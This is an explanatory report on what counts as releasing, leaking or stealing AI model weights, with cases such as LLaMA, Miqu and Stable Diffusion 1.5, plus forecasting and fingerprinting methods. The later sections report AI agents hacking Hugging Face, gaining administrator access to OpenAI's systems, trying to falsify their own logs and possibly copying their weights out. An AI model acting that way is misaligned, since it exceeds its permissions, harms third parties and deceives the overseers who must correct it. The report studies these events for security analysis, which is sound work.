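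Outside evaluators often need much less than a copy of the weights. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has measured the hacking abilities of closed models including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and an evaluator can run tests of that kind by sending a model tasks and scoring what it does. An evaluator who wants to study a model's internal workings may need to read the weights. A developer can allow this on its own computers, with software that lets the evaluator inspect every weight but blocks copying.

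| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who controls them | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a chatbot or API | Developer or its host | Developer | Hosted access |
| Host or customer with encrypted weights and no key | Host or customer | Developer | No transfer of a usable copy |
| Host or customer with files it can run | Host or customer | Host or customer, within a contract | Restricted sharing |
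| Scientist approved for AlphaFold 3 | Scientist | Scientist, within Google's terms | Restricted sharing |
| Evaluator working on the developer's computers | Developer | Developer | Inspection without a transfer |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Downloader | Downloader, within any licence | Public release |

The word "within" in the table obscures a weakness of contracts. A contract lets the developer sue over a breach, but a customer who has the weights as ordinary files can break it in the time it takes to copy them. A regulator worried about theft should therefore count everyone who can copy the weights, including hosts and customers. For forecasters, a question about whether a company's weights will reach "any third party" could resolve Yes because of an ordinary hosting deal, which the question writer probably didn't intend.

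### When a release happens

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and immediately offered it through an API. It promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) gave the planned time as midnight UTC. On 25 July, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page where the weights were due to appear, still had a countdown clock and the heading "Upcoming release". On 27 July, Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot had published the weights as promised.

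For 11 days, then, people called K3 an open model while the public had only hosted access to it. On 20 July, either Yes or No was a defensible answer to whether Moonshot had released K3. If the question was about the weights, the answer was No, because Moonshot could still have delayed or cancelled their publication. The final date also depends on the time zone. Midnight UTC on 27 July was 8 a.m. in Beijing but 5 p.m. on 26 July in San Francisco, so the answer to a question that closed at the end of 26 July could depend on which time zone the question used.

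The download was 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights, or about 4.5 bits per weight, which suggests that Moonshot published a quantised copy. A forecasting question that required "full-precision weights" might have had to resolve No, even though the release was plainly public.

Z.ai also announced a model before publishing its weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in August 2026 the company was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. By 16 October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks. A developer's stated intention to publish is useful evidence for a forecaster, but safety work can take longer than expected or uncover a reason to cancel.

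A Microsoft research team published the weights of its language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew them within about a day, explaining that it had missed a toxicity test required before release. By then, people had downloaded the weights, and some reposted them elsewhere.

The release date should still be the day the team first let the public download the model. A question about whether Microsoft would publish WizardLM-2 by the end of April should resolve Yes, but one about whether Microsoft would be offering it on 30 April should resolve No.

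It is less obvious whether Microsoft had given permission, since the team had skipped one of the company's checks. But a post from the developer's official account is reasonable evidence of permission, because outsiders can't be expected to verify that internal checks were completed. The team also posted the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and allows redistribution. People who reposted those copies were relying on permission the team had already given, so the later copies were not leaks. The case would be different if an intruder had taken over the account and posted the files.

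For most purposes, the best date for a public release is the day an ordinary member of the public could first download a complete, usable set of weights with the developer's permission. Writers of forecasting questions may reasonably use another date, such as the announcement date, if they state it. If they also require the weights to stay online, they should give a minimum period, because otherwise it is unclear whether one day is enough.

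### How the date changes Epoch's estimate

Policymakers care how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI's researchers have described this lag as a window for studying new capabilities before open models have them. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. In May 2026 it published an estimate of four months for January to May of that year.

Epoch calculates the later figure from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day, it finds the highest-scoring open-weight model available by then. It compares that model with the leading models of the past and looks for the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better. The lag for day t is:

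lag(t) = t − c(t)

where c(t) is that earlier date. Epoch averages the lag over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates them many times from resampled test results. An open model counts as having plausibly caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations.

Now suppose an open model has two possible release dates, d days apart. With the later date, the previous open model remains the best available for d more days. If the previous model matches a leader from m days further back, the average lag rises by:

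d × m / 148

If the gap between hosted access and downloadable weights were 11 days, as it was for K3, and the two open models were 90 days apart, the average would rise by just under 7 days. K3 appeared after Epoch's window closed, so this is only an illustration. For Kimi K2.5, which falls within the window, Epoch's table lists a version release date of 27 January and a publication date of 2 February. Again assuming 90 days between the open models, that 6-day difference would move the average by less than 4 days.

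The effect is larger for a single model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates lag by subtracting the date when a proprietary model first reached a given score from the date when an open model reached it. Each day between K3's announcement and the publication of its weights therefore adds a day to its lag. Counting from the announcement would make K3 look 11 days closer to the closed models than it was for people who wanted a copy.

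The date of the closed model can matter much more. Epoch's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a version release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later, when customers could use it. An open model compared with o3 would seem almost four months further behind if the lag were measured from the announcement instead of the release, a difference about as large as Epoch's whole estimate for 2026. A fair comparison of what people could use should measure from the date the closed model became available as a service to the date the open model's weights became available to download. Epoch treats release dates as certain, which is reasonable once it has chosen which event to count, but that choice affects the lag it measures.

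Epoch's four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models becomes six months if the open model's best-estimate score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be wider, partly because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. A developer that shares a model only with selected partners may have advanced the state of the art months before that model appears in a public comparison.

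In cyber capability, the lag between closed and open-weight models depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it performed about as well as a closed model from the previous November, a lag of seven months. In October, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Z.ai described that model before publishing its weights, so the lag shows how long defenders had to prepare only if it is counted to the date attackers could download the weights.

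## Leaks and thefts, and whether they count as release

Attackers can also get weights that the developer never published. Someone may steal them, an approved recipient may pass them on, or an employee may upload them by mistake. Whether people call the model "released" often depends on how much they think permission matters.

A developer *permits* a transfer if someone with authority over the weights agrees to it beforehand. Permission covers particular recipients, and can also cover a particular date. A company that sends its weights to one researcher hasn't agreed to let the researcher's friends have them. An engineer who can post files on the company's public page may not have the authority to make them public, and organisations that built a model together may disagree about which of them has that authority.

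In five kinds of event, permission is missing or in doubt:

| Event | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Public leak | Someone makes the weights public against the developer's wishes | Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 |
| Secret theft | Someone takes the weights and keeps the copy private | NovelAI, October 2022, until the files appeared online |
| Accidental upload | The developer's own staff expose the weights by mistake | OpenAI's gpt-oss, reportedly, August 2025 |
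| Early publication | Weights that the developer had decided to publish get out before the planned date | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 |
| Disputed publication | One party publishes the weights and another denies its right to do so | Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 |

These categories can overlap. The gpt-oss upload, if it happened, was both accidental and early. Accidental and early uploads are also leaks, because the public gets the weights without permission. But they raise different questions from leaks of weights that the developer never wanted to release.

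### LLaMA: from approved researchers to everyone

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, through restricted sharing. Researchers had to apply and accept a non-commercial licence, and Meta said it would decide case by case on applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the family outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 of the tasks used to test it.

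On 3 March a BitTorrent link to Meta's LLaMA models appeared on the message board 4chan. Futurism's *Loose Lips* concluded that the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. One GitHub user's copy went offline after Meta called it an unauthorised distribution that infringed its copyright. But 4chan users claimed to be running the models on their own machines, and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that the download had spread across various AI communities.

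Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* uses "release" for both Meta's restricted sharing of the model and the leak. Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the company's "current release strategy", meaning sharing the model with approved researchers. The reporter wrote that "the public release of LLaMa" had circumvented Meta's protections.

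There are at least three defensible answers to when Meta's LLaMA was released: 24 February, when Meta began sharing it; 3 March, when the public could first download it; or neither date, because Meta had not agreed to a public release on either.

### Thefts that stay secret

A thief may prefer not to publish anything. Posting the weights would alert the developer and give the thief's rivals the same model.

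In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND sorted possible attackers into five groups by resources and skill. From weakest to strongest, they are amateurs; professional hackers who look for easy opportunities; crime syndicates and company insiders; leading state-level cyber organisations on routine operations; and the most capable of these organisations on top-priority operations. RAND's five security levels correspond to these groups, so a company at level three should be able to withstand syndicates and insiders, but not a serious effort by a leading state. Recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or below.

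Different attackers might want a model's weights because the files hold the results of the computing, data and research used to train it. A rival company could avoid much of that expense by stealing them. A criminal could remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring, and a state could use it for intelligence or military work. The intruder might also be an AI system, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

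Thefts that stay secret can't be cited, so the available cases are ones that came to light. In October 2022, someone broke into the systems of Anlatan, which owns NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images. The files for NovelAI's image model were soon circulating online. The theft also became a leak once the files were available to anyone and not only the intruder.

Anlatan then tried to have the copies removed. It complained to GitHub about pages that it said enabled people to use its software unlawfully, and said it had now twice caught the same user distributing its model and development code. On 12 November 2022, about a month after the breach, it sent Google notices saying that people were using a page on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, to distribute its leaked checkpoints.

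Copies had evidently survived for at least that long, and they may also have survived inside other models. A Hugging Face user reproduced the Google notices in a thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. The title accuses Anything V3, a freely downloadable image model, of infringing copyright. Another user replied that Anlatan had sent no notice about that model and told people not to trust throwaway accounts, so the accusation is weak evidence that Anything V3 contains the leaked weights. But if someone did fine-tune the leaked weights and publish the result, anyone who downloaded that model would have a derivative of Anlatan's weights, perhaps without having heard of the breach.

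### Uploads before the launch date

Meta planned to publish Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest language model, on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the model had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* dated the first report to early morning on the 23rd. The two accounts may describe the same moment, since afternoon in the United States is the next morning in China.

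NewBeeNLP reported a download size of about 763.84 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, or 754 in software that counts gigabytes in powers of two. The reported size is therefore consistent with a complete copy, but it doesn't prove that the file was genuine. The early Hugging Face page had disappeared, apparently because its owner had failed to make it private in time, and a related GitHub page no longer worked, but archived download links survived.

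Meta launched Llama 3.1 405B as planned, so within about a day of the leak everyone could get the weights with Meta's permission. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the official launch day as the release date, not the day of the leak.

Meta still had not permitted the leak. Before the launch, Meta could have postponed it or replaced the files if it found a fault. Someone who downloaded the model on 22 July took that choice away, even if Meta never wanted to use it.

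There is less evidence for the gpt-oss upload. *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, a forum post by the user skadamat, links to a post on X whose ID encodes the date 1 August 2025. Commenters disagreed about how to describe the upload. One preferred "uploads" and then suggested that OpenAI had done it "accidentally on purpose", while another wrote "accidentally reveals". A third asked why it couldn't be mere ineptitude.

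OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the incident publicly, and it is unclear whether anyone saved a complete set of weights. Four days later, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence. After that, any surviving early copy would have added little to what the public could do, unless it differed from the official version. But an early copy could have decided the outcome of a forecasting question that closed on 3 August.

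### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two companies that disagreed

In October 2022 Runway, which makes AI tools for artists and film-makers, posted Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. It was a new version of an image generator that the public associated with another company, Stability AI. Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* (2022) calls Stability the brains behind the generator but credits its creation to German academics and Patrick Esser, who worked at Runway.

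Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability had called the model "a leak of their IP", and that Hugging Face didn't know what agreements, if any, the two companies had made. Hugging Face marked the page as having disputed rights and invited both companies to reply in public, but kept the option of disabling the page later.

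Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach, that Esser and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, and that the researchers had published their work and code the year before. He also thanked Stability for its "compute donation", which implied that Stability had paid for computing and not for control of the result. Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

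Stability didn't explain itself there. One commenter guessed that the company had misunderstood the licence or mistaken the files for a different model, then realised the dispute would bring bad publicity. Another argued that nobody could steal version 1.5, because it was made by further training an earlier version whose licence irrevocably lets people distribute derivatives. They applied the same argument to NovelAI's leaked models, which were also built on Stable Diffusion.

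That argument works better for Runway than for whoever broke into Anlatan. The licence permits people to distribute derivatives, and Runway, which said it had helped to make the model, could rely on that permission. But the licence doesn't require a company to share a derivative it has kept private, or entitle a stranger to take it from the company's servers.

Runway later deleted its page for the model, which changed little except where people got it. Users noticed in August 2024 that the page was gone, according to muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*. In another thread, started by aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone who couldn't open the page learned of another one with the same content. Comfy-Org describes the file in its archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as the exact original, with the same hash.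 A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a match means in practice that every weight is the same.

### The case for calling a leak a release

On what might be called the outcome view, a leak is a release because the public can now use the model. NTIA points out that once weights are widely available, other people can alter the model and run it outside the developer's sight and control. The same is true after a leak. Someone who downloaded LLaMA through 4chan could run and alter it just as an approved researcher could. Supporters of this view can argue that a rule that exists because of these consequences should cover every event that produces them.

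Leaks and publications have mostly the same consequences, but they don't reach quite the same people. A hospital will probably avoid a leaked model whose owner is sending takedown notices, and a website may refuse to host it, but a fraudster is less likely to care. A leak may therefore bring many of the dangers of publication with fewer of the benefits, which is a reason both to take leaks seriously and to record them separately from publications.

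The conclusion does not hold for every rule either. An agency that monitors which capabilities the public has should count LLaMA as publicly available from 3 March 2023, whoever posted it. But a rule that requires developers to test a model before releasing it governs a decision. Meta could have tested LLaMA before sending it to researchers, but it made no decision on 3 March that a test could have informed. Applying the rule to that date would require Meta to prepare for someone else's act.

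### The case against

On the act view, release is something a developer decides to do. NTIA generally writes this way, for example when it recommends supporting "developers electing to make model weights widely available". The argument is that people hold companies responsible for their choices, so saying that a company released weights that leaked blames the victim for something it didn't choose to do.

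Supporters of this view can add that calling a leak a "release" hides a security failure. Someone who reads that "Meta released LLaMA in March 2023" has no reason to ask who passed on the files, or why one recipient could expose the whole model.

These two complaints are compatible, even though one makes the developer look better and the other makes it look worse, because they concern different faults. Meta didn't decide to give LLaMA to everyone, but it did decide to send complete, copyable files to outside researchers, and it could have foreseen that one of them might share the files. After the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." On the act view, "open sourcing" is the wrong term for what Meta did with the weights. His criticism can still hold, since a company can distribute a model too freely without publishing it.

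The act view is therefore weakest if its supporters conclude that a developer who didn't release the weights isn't responsible for their getting out. A bank that leaves its vault open and is robbed hasn't given its money away, but its customers could still reasonably blame it for the loss.

Loose labels also make records harder to use. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, has both "AI Model Theft" and "Source Code Leak" in its headline. The alleged theft was distillation and the leak was of Claude Code, so neither event involved a transfer of weights. Someone counting stolen models from headlines would include a model whose weights were not taken. Similarly, if "release" covered leaks, a list of releases would mix companies that chose to publish with companies that lost control of their files.

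The act view gives the clearer meaning of "release", but the outcome view is often the better guide to what a rule should cover. Drafters can avoid having to settle what "release" means on its own by using a more specific phrase. A drafter who cares about public access can write "weights that the public can download, with or without the developer's permission", and one who wants to regulate the developer's decision can write "public release by the developer".

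### A leak with suspected approval

Suppose an executive wants to avoid a safety review that the law requires before a public release. She quietly tells an engineer to leave the weights on an open page for an hour, and the company then announces a leak. On the outcome view, her instruction makes no difference, because the public got the weights either way. On the act view, this was a public release if she had authority over the weights, but it would have been a leak if the engineer had acted alone.

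Outsiders will seldom know whether a developer authorised an upload. A law that counts only authorised publication as release would therefore give companies a reason to stage leaks, while one that counts any public availability would punish a company for an honest mistake. One compromise is to presume that the developer authorised the upload when weights appear on its own account, and let it rebut this with evidence such as internal messages, access records and prompt removal. The presumption should be stronger if the upload comes with an announcement and a licence, as WizardLM-2 did, than if the files appear without explanation.

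Suspicion alone shouldn't change the classification. The commenter who suggested that OpenAI had uploaded gpt-oss "accidentally on purpose" offered no evidence that anyone had ordered the upload, and a company preparing a launch has many chances to make a mistake.

### A leak that the developer later accepts

A developer may accept a leak because fighting it seems pointless, or even because it likes the attention. Mistral, for example, didn't demand the removal of its model that leaked in 2024. Later acceptance matters little on the outcome view, because the public already had the weights. It can matter a great deal on the act view, but only from the day the developer accepts the leak.

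It is simpler to say that Llama 3.1 leaked on 22 July and that Meta published it on 23 July than to backdate the release to the leak. If the official launch retroactively made the leak a public release, a forecasting question that closed on the night of the 22nd would have one answer when it closed and another the next day. A developer's later permission also covers only the weights it published. If the leaked files were an earlier checkpoint, the official launch wouldn't cover them. Comparing hashes would be one way to detect a difference.

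A licence for the leaked files, or a statement that people may keep and share them, would be clear evidence that a company has accepted a leak. Silence is not enough, because a company may stop sending takedown notices to save on legal fees.

Stability's withdrawal of its complaint is harder to interpret. If Stability had the right to block publication, the model was at first a leak, which Stability may then have decided to tolerate. If Runway was entitled to publish all along, the complaint was mistaken and the model was never a leak. The second reading fits Runway's account and the licence better, and Stability didn't defend its claim in the thread. On that reading, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a public release from the day Runway posted it. To avoid waiting for companies to settle similar disputes, a forecasting question could specify that publication by any credited developer counts.

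### A state that never publishes

Suppose an intelligence agency steals a leading model and keeps it on a classified network, where nobody else can download it. The agency can run the model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack other countries' computers.

Under both views, this is not a release, because the developer didn't choose to transfer the weights and the public can't use them. Yet it may be worse for the developer's own country than a leak, because an adversary has the model, independent researchers can't study it, and defenders may not know they need to prepare.

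It would be better for a rule about espionage to name theft directly, and to apply from the moment the thief has a usable copy, than to rely on a broader definition of release. Someone who holds the outcome view might say that weights are released whenever a dangerous outsider can use them, but the word would then depend on judgements about who is dangerous. Counting any outsider would be worse, because the copy a developer sends to a hospital would also be a release. The agency's copy would become a leak only if the agency, or someone who took it from the agency, made it public.

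## Confirmed, credible and merely claimed transfers

If an intelligence agency hides its stolen copy of the weights and the developer never notices the theft, the public has no evidence of it. Usually there is some evidence, such as files on a message board, a company statement or a newspaper story with one unnamed source, but it is hard to judge how much each of these shows.

Fully proving a transfer requires showing that a copy of the weights exists outside the developer's control, that it is genuine, and that a particular party holds it. Posting a large file online shows that the file exists, but it could be a different model under a famous name. A developer whose network records show its weights going to an unknown server knows that a genuine copy exists, but may not know who has it.

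Whether a transfer counts as confirmed depends on what the public knows. If someone steals a developer's weights in March and the developer admits it in October, the transfer counts as confirmed from October.

### A ladder of evidence

These kinds of evidence run roughly from strongest to weakest, and any of the first three can make a transfer confirmed:

| Evidence | Does a copy exist? | Is it genuine? | Who holds it? | How it can mislead |
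|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the copy | Yes | Yes, if the test is sound | Unknown | A poor or rigged test can match unrelated models |
| Acknowledgement by the developer | Yes | Usually | Sometimes known | The developer may be mistaken or play down the loss |
| Formal attribution by a government | Usually | Sometimes | Named | The evidence may be secret and the motives political |
| Reporting with several independent sources | Probably | Sometimes | Sometimes known | The sources may all have heard it from one person |
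| A single unnamed source | Possibly | Rarely shown | Possibly known | The source may have a grudge or confuse access with a copy |
| An anonymous boast | Doubtful | Not shown | Unknown | Lying costs nothing, and the boaster may want money |

Tests come first because other people can repeat them, so nobody has to trust the tester. But they don't show who holds the weights, and a government with spies and seized computers is much better placed to find out.

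A developer's admission that it has lost its weights is strong evidence. The admission alarms customers and investors, so the company has little reason to invent the loss. It has more reason to describe the lost model as old or unimportant, so the details deserve less trust than the admission itself.

A government's attribution is harder to judge from outside. After US agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026, CNN reported that China's foreign ministry had warned against "unfounded accusations" and that the US Treasury Secretary had threatened sanctions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later published a report, with a classified annex, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The finding may be correct, but outsiders can't read the annex, and both governments have a stake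 in the answer. An accusation of weight theft would probably raise the same problem.

Two newspapers provide independent evidence only if their sources learned of the transfer separately. If both spoke to engineers who had read the same internal email, a mistake in the email would mislead both. A source who hears that outsiders "got" a model may also not know whether they got its weights or a login. Some coverage of the Mythos incident in April did not make this distinction either.

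An anonymous boast is worth very little until the boaster produces some files. Then other people can test them.

### Fingerprinting a copy

A hash matches only an exact copy, so researchers try to recognise quantised or fine-tuned copies by looking for a *fingerprint*, a trait that survives such changes. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys both intrinsic fingerprints, which ordinary training leaves in a model, and fingerprints that the owner plants. The tester measures how similar the suspect model's fingerprint is to the owner's and declares a match above some threshold. The tester can choose this threshold by testing models unrelated to the owner's. Lowering it catches more real copies but also raises the risk of accusing innocent developers.

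Some tests need the suspect model's weights, which are available after a public leak. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's base family from the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request. For all 76 models tested, derived from six base families, the closest match was the true family. Results were clearest for quantised copies and least clear for merged models. Eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01.

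A regulator would face a harder problem, because the experiment's six candidates always included the right answer, while a disputed model might not descend from any candidate the regulator tests. A thief who removes a model's refusals might also weaken the pattern the test relies on.

A test that has made no mistakes so far can still have a substantial error rate. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports no false matches in 100 responses from each of three base models. But if the true rate were 3 per cent, the chance of 100 responses without a false match would still be about 5 per cent:

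0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The researchers could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate for each model was below about 3 per cent, and they based their threshold on that upper limit instead of zero. Pooling the results into 300 clean responses would have lowered the limit to about 1 per cent, but they kept the results separate because pooling would assume all three models had the same rate.

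Asking more questions can make a false accusation much less likely. Suppose each response from an unrelated model has a 3 per cent chance of matching, independently of the others. If the tester asks 20 questions and requires at least four matches, the chance of wrongly accusing that model is about 0.3 per cent. If the responses aren't independent, the risk could be higher.

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the tester has to rely on its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model for a single token and compares how often it gives each answer. The paper reports an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent across 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. This means that false matches and missed matches each occurred 7.3 per cent of the time at the threshold where they were equally common.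 At that rate, a developer that compared its model with 164 unrelated ones would expect about 12 false matches.

The test also identified a model's family correctly only 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but too unreliable to prove descent by itself. In one case, the researchers found a service sold under a proprietary brand whose answers they could not distinguish from those of an open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

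An accuser can also cheat by choosing inputs that make unrelated models look similar. *SELF* (2025) shows this with HuRef, an earlier fingerprinting method whose result depends on the text the tester gives the models. By searching for suitable text, the researchers raised the apparent similarity between Llama 2 7B and an unrelated Qwen model from 28 to 95 per cent without changing either model. Their method avoids this weakness by calculating the fingerprint from the weights. If a test depends on inputs, the parties should agree on them beforehand or let a neutral tester choose them.

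Even a genuine match may not prove that anyone copied weights. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way for a developer to mark its model's outputs so that a model trained on them picks up the mark. The test gives an upper limit on the chance of a false positive, but a positive result shows only that the suspect model learned from the marked outputs, which would support an accusation of distillation. To prove a transfer of weights, a developer needs a fingerprint that carries over when weights are copied but not when a model is distilled.

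### Miqu: from anonymous upload to confirmation

In late January 2024 an account called miqudev posted a language model named Miqu on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to the files on 4chan. Anyone could download and run the model, so a usable copy clearly existed, but people didn't know whose model it was.

Early testers found that the model performed about as well as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, according to The Decoder. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a hosted service. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* recounts speculation that Mistral itself had covertly leaked the model, or that an employee or customer had done so without permission.

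These scores were weak evidence of Miqu's origin, because unrelated models can perform equally well. A fingerprint might not have settled the matter either. Miqu turned out to be Mistral's retrained version of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and adapt, so a match with Llama 2 would have left thousands of possible makers. To connect Miqu to Mistral, a tester needed to compare it with Mistral's original weights or a hosted version of the same model. This is a general problem with leaks from closed developers, because even though anyone can test what a leaked model does, often only the developer can check it against the original.

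On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model. The watermark, a hidden mark that the owner can recognise, may have let Mistral identify the files with certainty, but Mensch didn't say whether the company had done so.

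He revealed in his post that Mistral had given the model to a customer, which was restricted sharing, and that the customer's employee had then leaked it. No test could have shown this. The admission is good evidence because it revealed that Mistral had lost control of one of its models. His description of the model as old calls for a little more caution, because it made the loss look smaller and he used the same post to advertise Mistral's progress since then.

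Users on Miqu's Hugging Face page were mostly pleased. In a thread titled *Might consider attribution*, some asked Mensch to publish the more precise 16-bit weights. Another user guessed that miqudev had no unquantised weights to post, which fits Mensch's account.

### Why secret transfers rarely reach the top of the ladder

Mensch confirmed the leak within days. Miqu's files were public, and users were already testing them and linking them to his company, Mistral. If the customer's employee had sold the files privately to a competitor, nobody outside the deal could have tested them, and Mistral might never have found out.

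The best evidence of a secret transfer comes from network records, informants and intercepted messages, and the people who have it may prefer not to disclose it. A developer might fear lawsuits and lost customers, or want to watch the thief without revealing that it has noticed the theft. A government that names the thief could expose an informant or reveal which communications it can read.

A list of confirmed transfers will therefore overrepresent leaks relative to thefts. The list would look the same whether secret thefts were very rare or fairly common, so the shortage of known cases is only modestly reassuring. But the shortage doesn't justify assuming that thefts are common, because a developer whose weights haven't been stolen also has no theft to announce and can't easily prove that no unauthorized copy exists.

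### Whether OpenAI's agents took any weights

This problem arose after OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools without step-by-step human direction) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They also gained deep access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. The agents might therefore have copied an OpenAI model's weights to an outside computer, perhaps those of the unreleased model that led the attack.

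No investigation has publicly reported that the agents took model weights. In its technical report, OpenAI says they obtained login credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. It also says they copied two private test files, of 16 and 731 megabytes. At 4 bits per weight, 731 megabytes could hold about 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Such secrets aren't weights, though they can give access to other systems.

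Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. This finding has no bearing on whether the agents copied OpenAI's models.

On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. OpenAI's account covers the credentials they could reach and the changes they made, but doesn't address whether they could reach weights. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, the company moved saved versions of the model to restricted storage, deleted copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also promised tighter control over access to weights in general.

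These steps are weak evidence of a transfer, because OpenAI would have had good reason to take them whether or not a copy had left. The model had just attacked another company, so it was sensible to keep staff from running it again. Companies routinely change keys after an intrusion, though the change might also suggest that OpenAI worried about who held the old ones.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which matters most here, or check the claims in OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but it was working on OpenAI's behalf.

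A commentator's post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, had already asked OpenAI to show that the model hadn't copied itself elsewhere. It concedes that such copying "doesn't seem all that likely" but argues that a company whose AI has escaped its test environment should have to convince independent experts that no copy remains outside its control. OpenAI can't prove this with certainty, but it could let outside reviewers inspect records of how much data left its network. A leading model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a transfer that large should be hard to miss. The agents had tried to falsify some of their own activity logs, so the reviewers would need records that the agents couldn't alter.

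In a copy of the page saved on 9 September, Metaculus' *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed to have taken OpenAI* showed a 7 per cent chance that the agents would be confirmed before 2027 to have taken any OpenAI weights. There were only 14 forecasters, and they were forecasting confirmation rather than whether the agents took weights. If they thought a real transfer had an even chance of being confirmed by then, and ignored the possibility of a false confirmation, the forecast would imply a 14 per cent chance that the agents took weights.

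This remains a possibility that OpenAI has not publicly ruled out. On the public evidence, it doesn't qualify as a credible but unverified transfer, because no source with access has reported one.

### Google's warning and Khanna's letters

In September 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were targeting "proprietary AI models and source code". According to CNN, the group named model weights among the assets that are valuable for espionage and extortion. In late 2025, by contrast, Google had seen no advanced persistent threat groups, which are usually state-backed, directly attacking leading models, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*. It had found many attempts at distillation by private companies and researchers.

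Google's September report apparently covers both attempts to obtain models and successful thefts. According to SecurityBrief US, it cites thefts of proprietary models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology. These categories are too broad to show whether a leading AI developer was among the victims. A hospital's proprietary model might be a small program that reads X-rays, and its theft would tell us little about the security of Claude or GPT. Google is well placed to know about such thefts because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates breaches, but outsiders can't check what was taken without the victims' names.

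Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* uses a distinction that helps separate these cases. It counts an event as an *incident* if it compromises information or a system, and as a *breach* only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. By that standard, the July attack was a breach of Hugging Face's data, because investigators confirmed what the agents took, but only an incident for OpenAI's weights. An attempt that the developer's defences stopped might not count as an incident at all.

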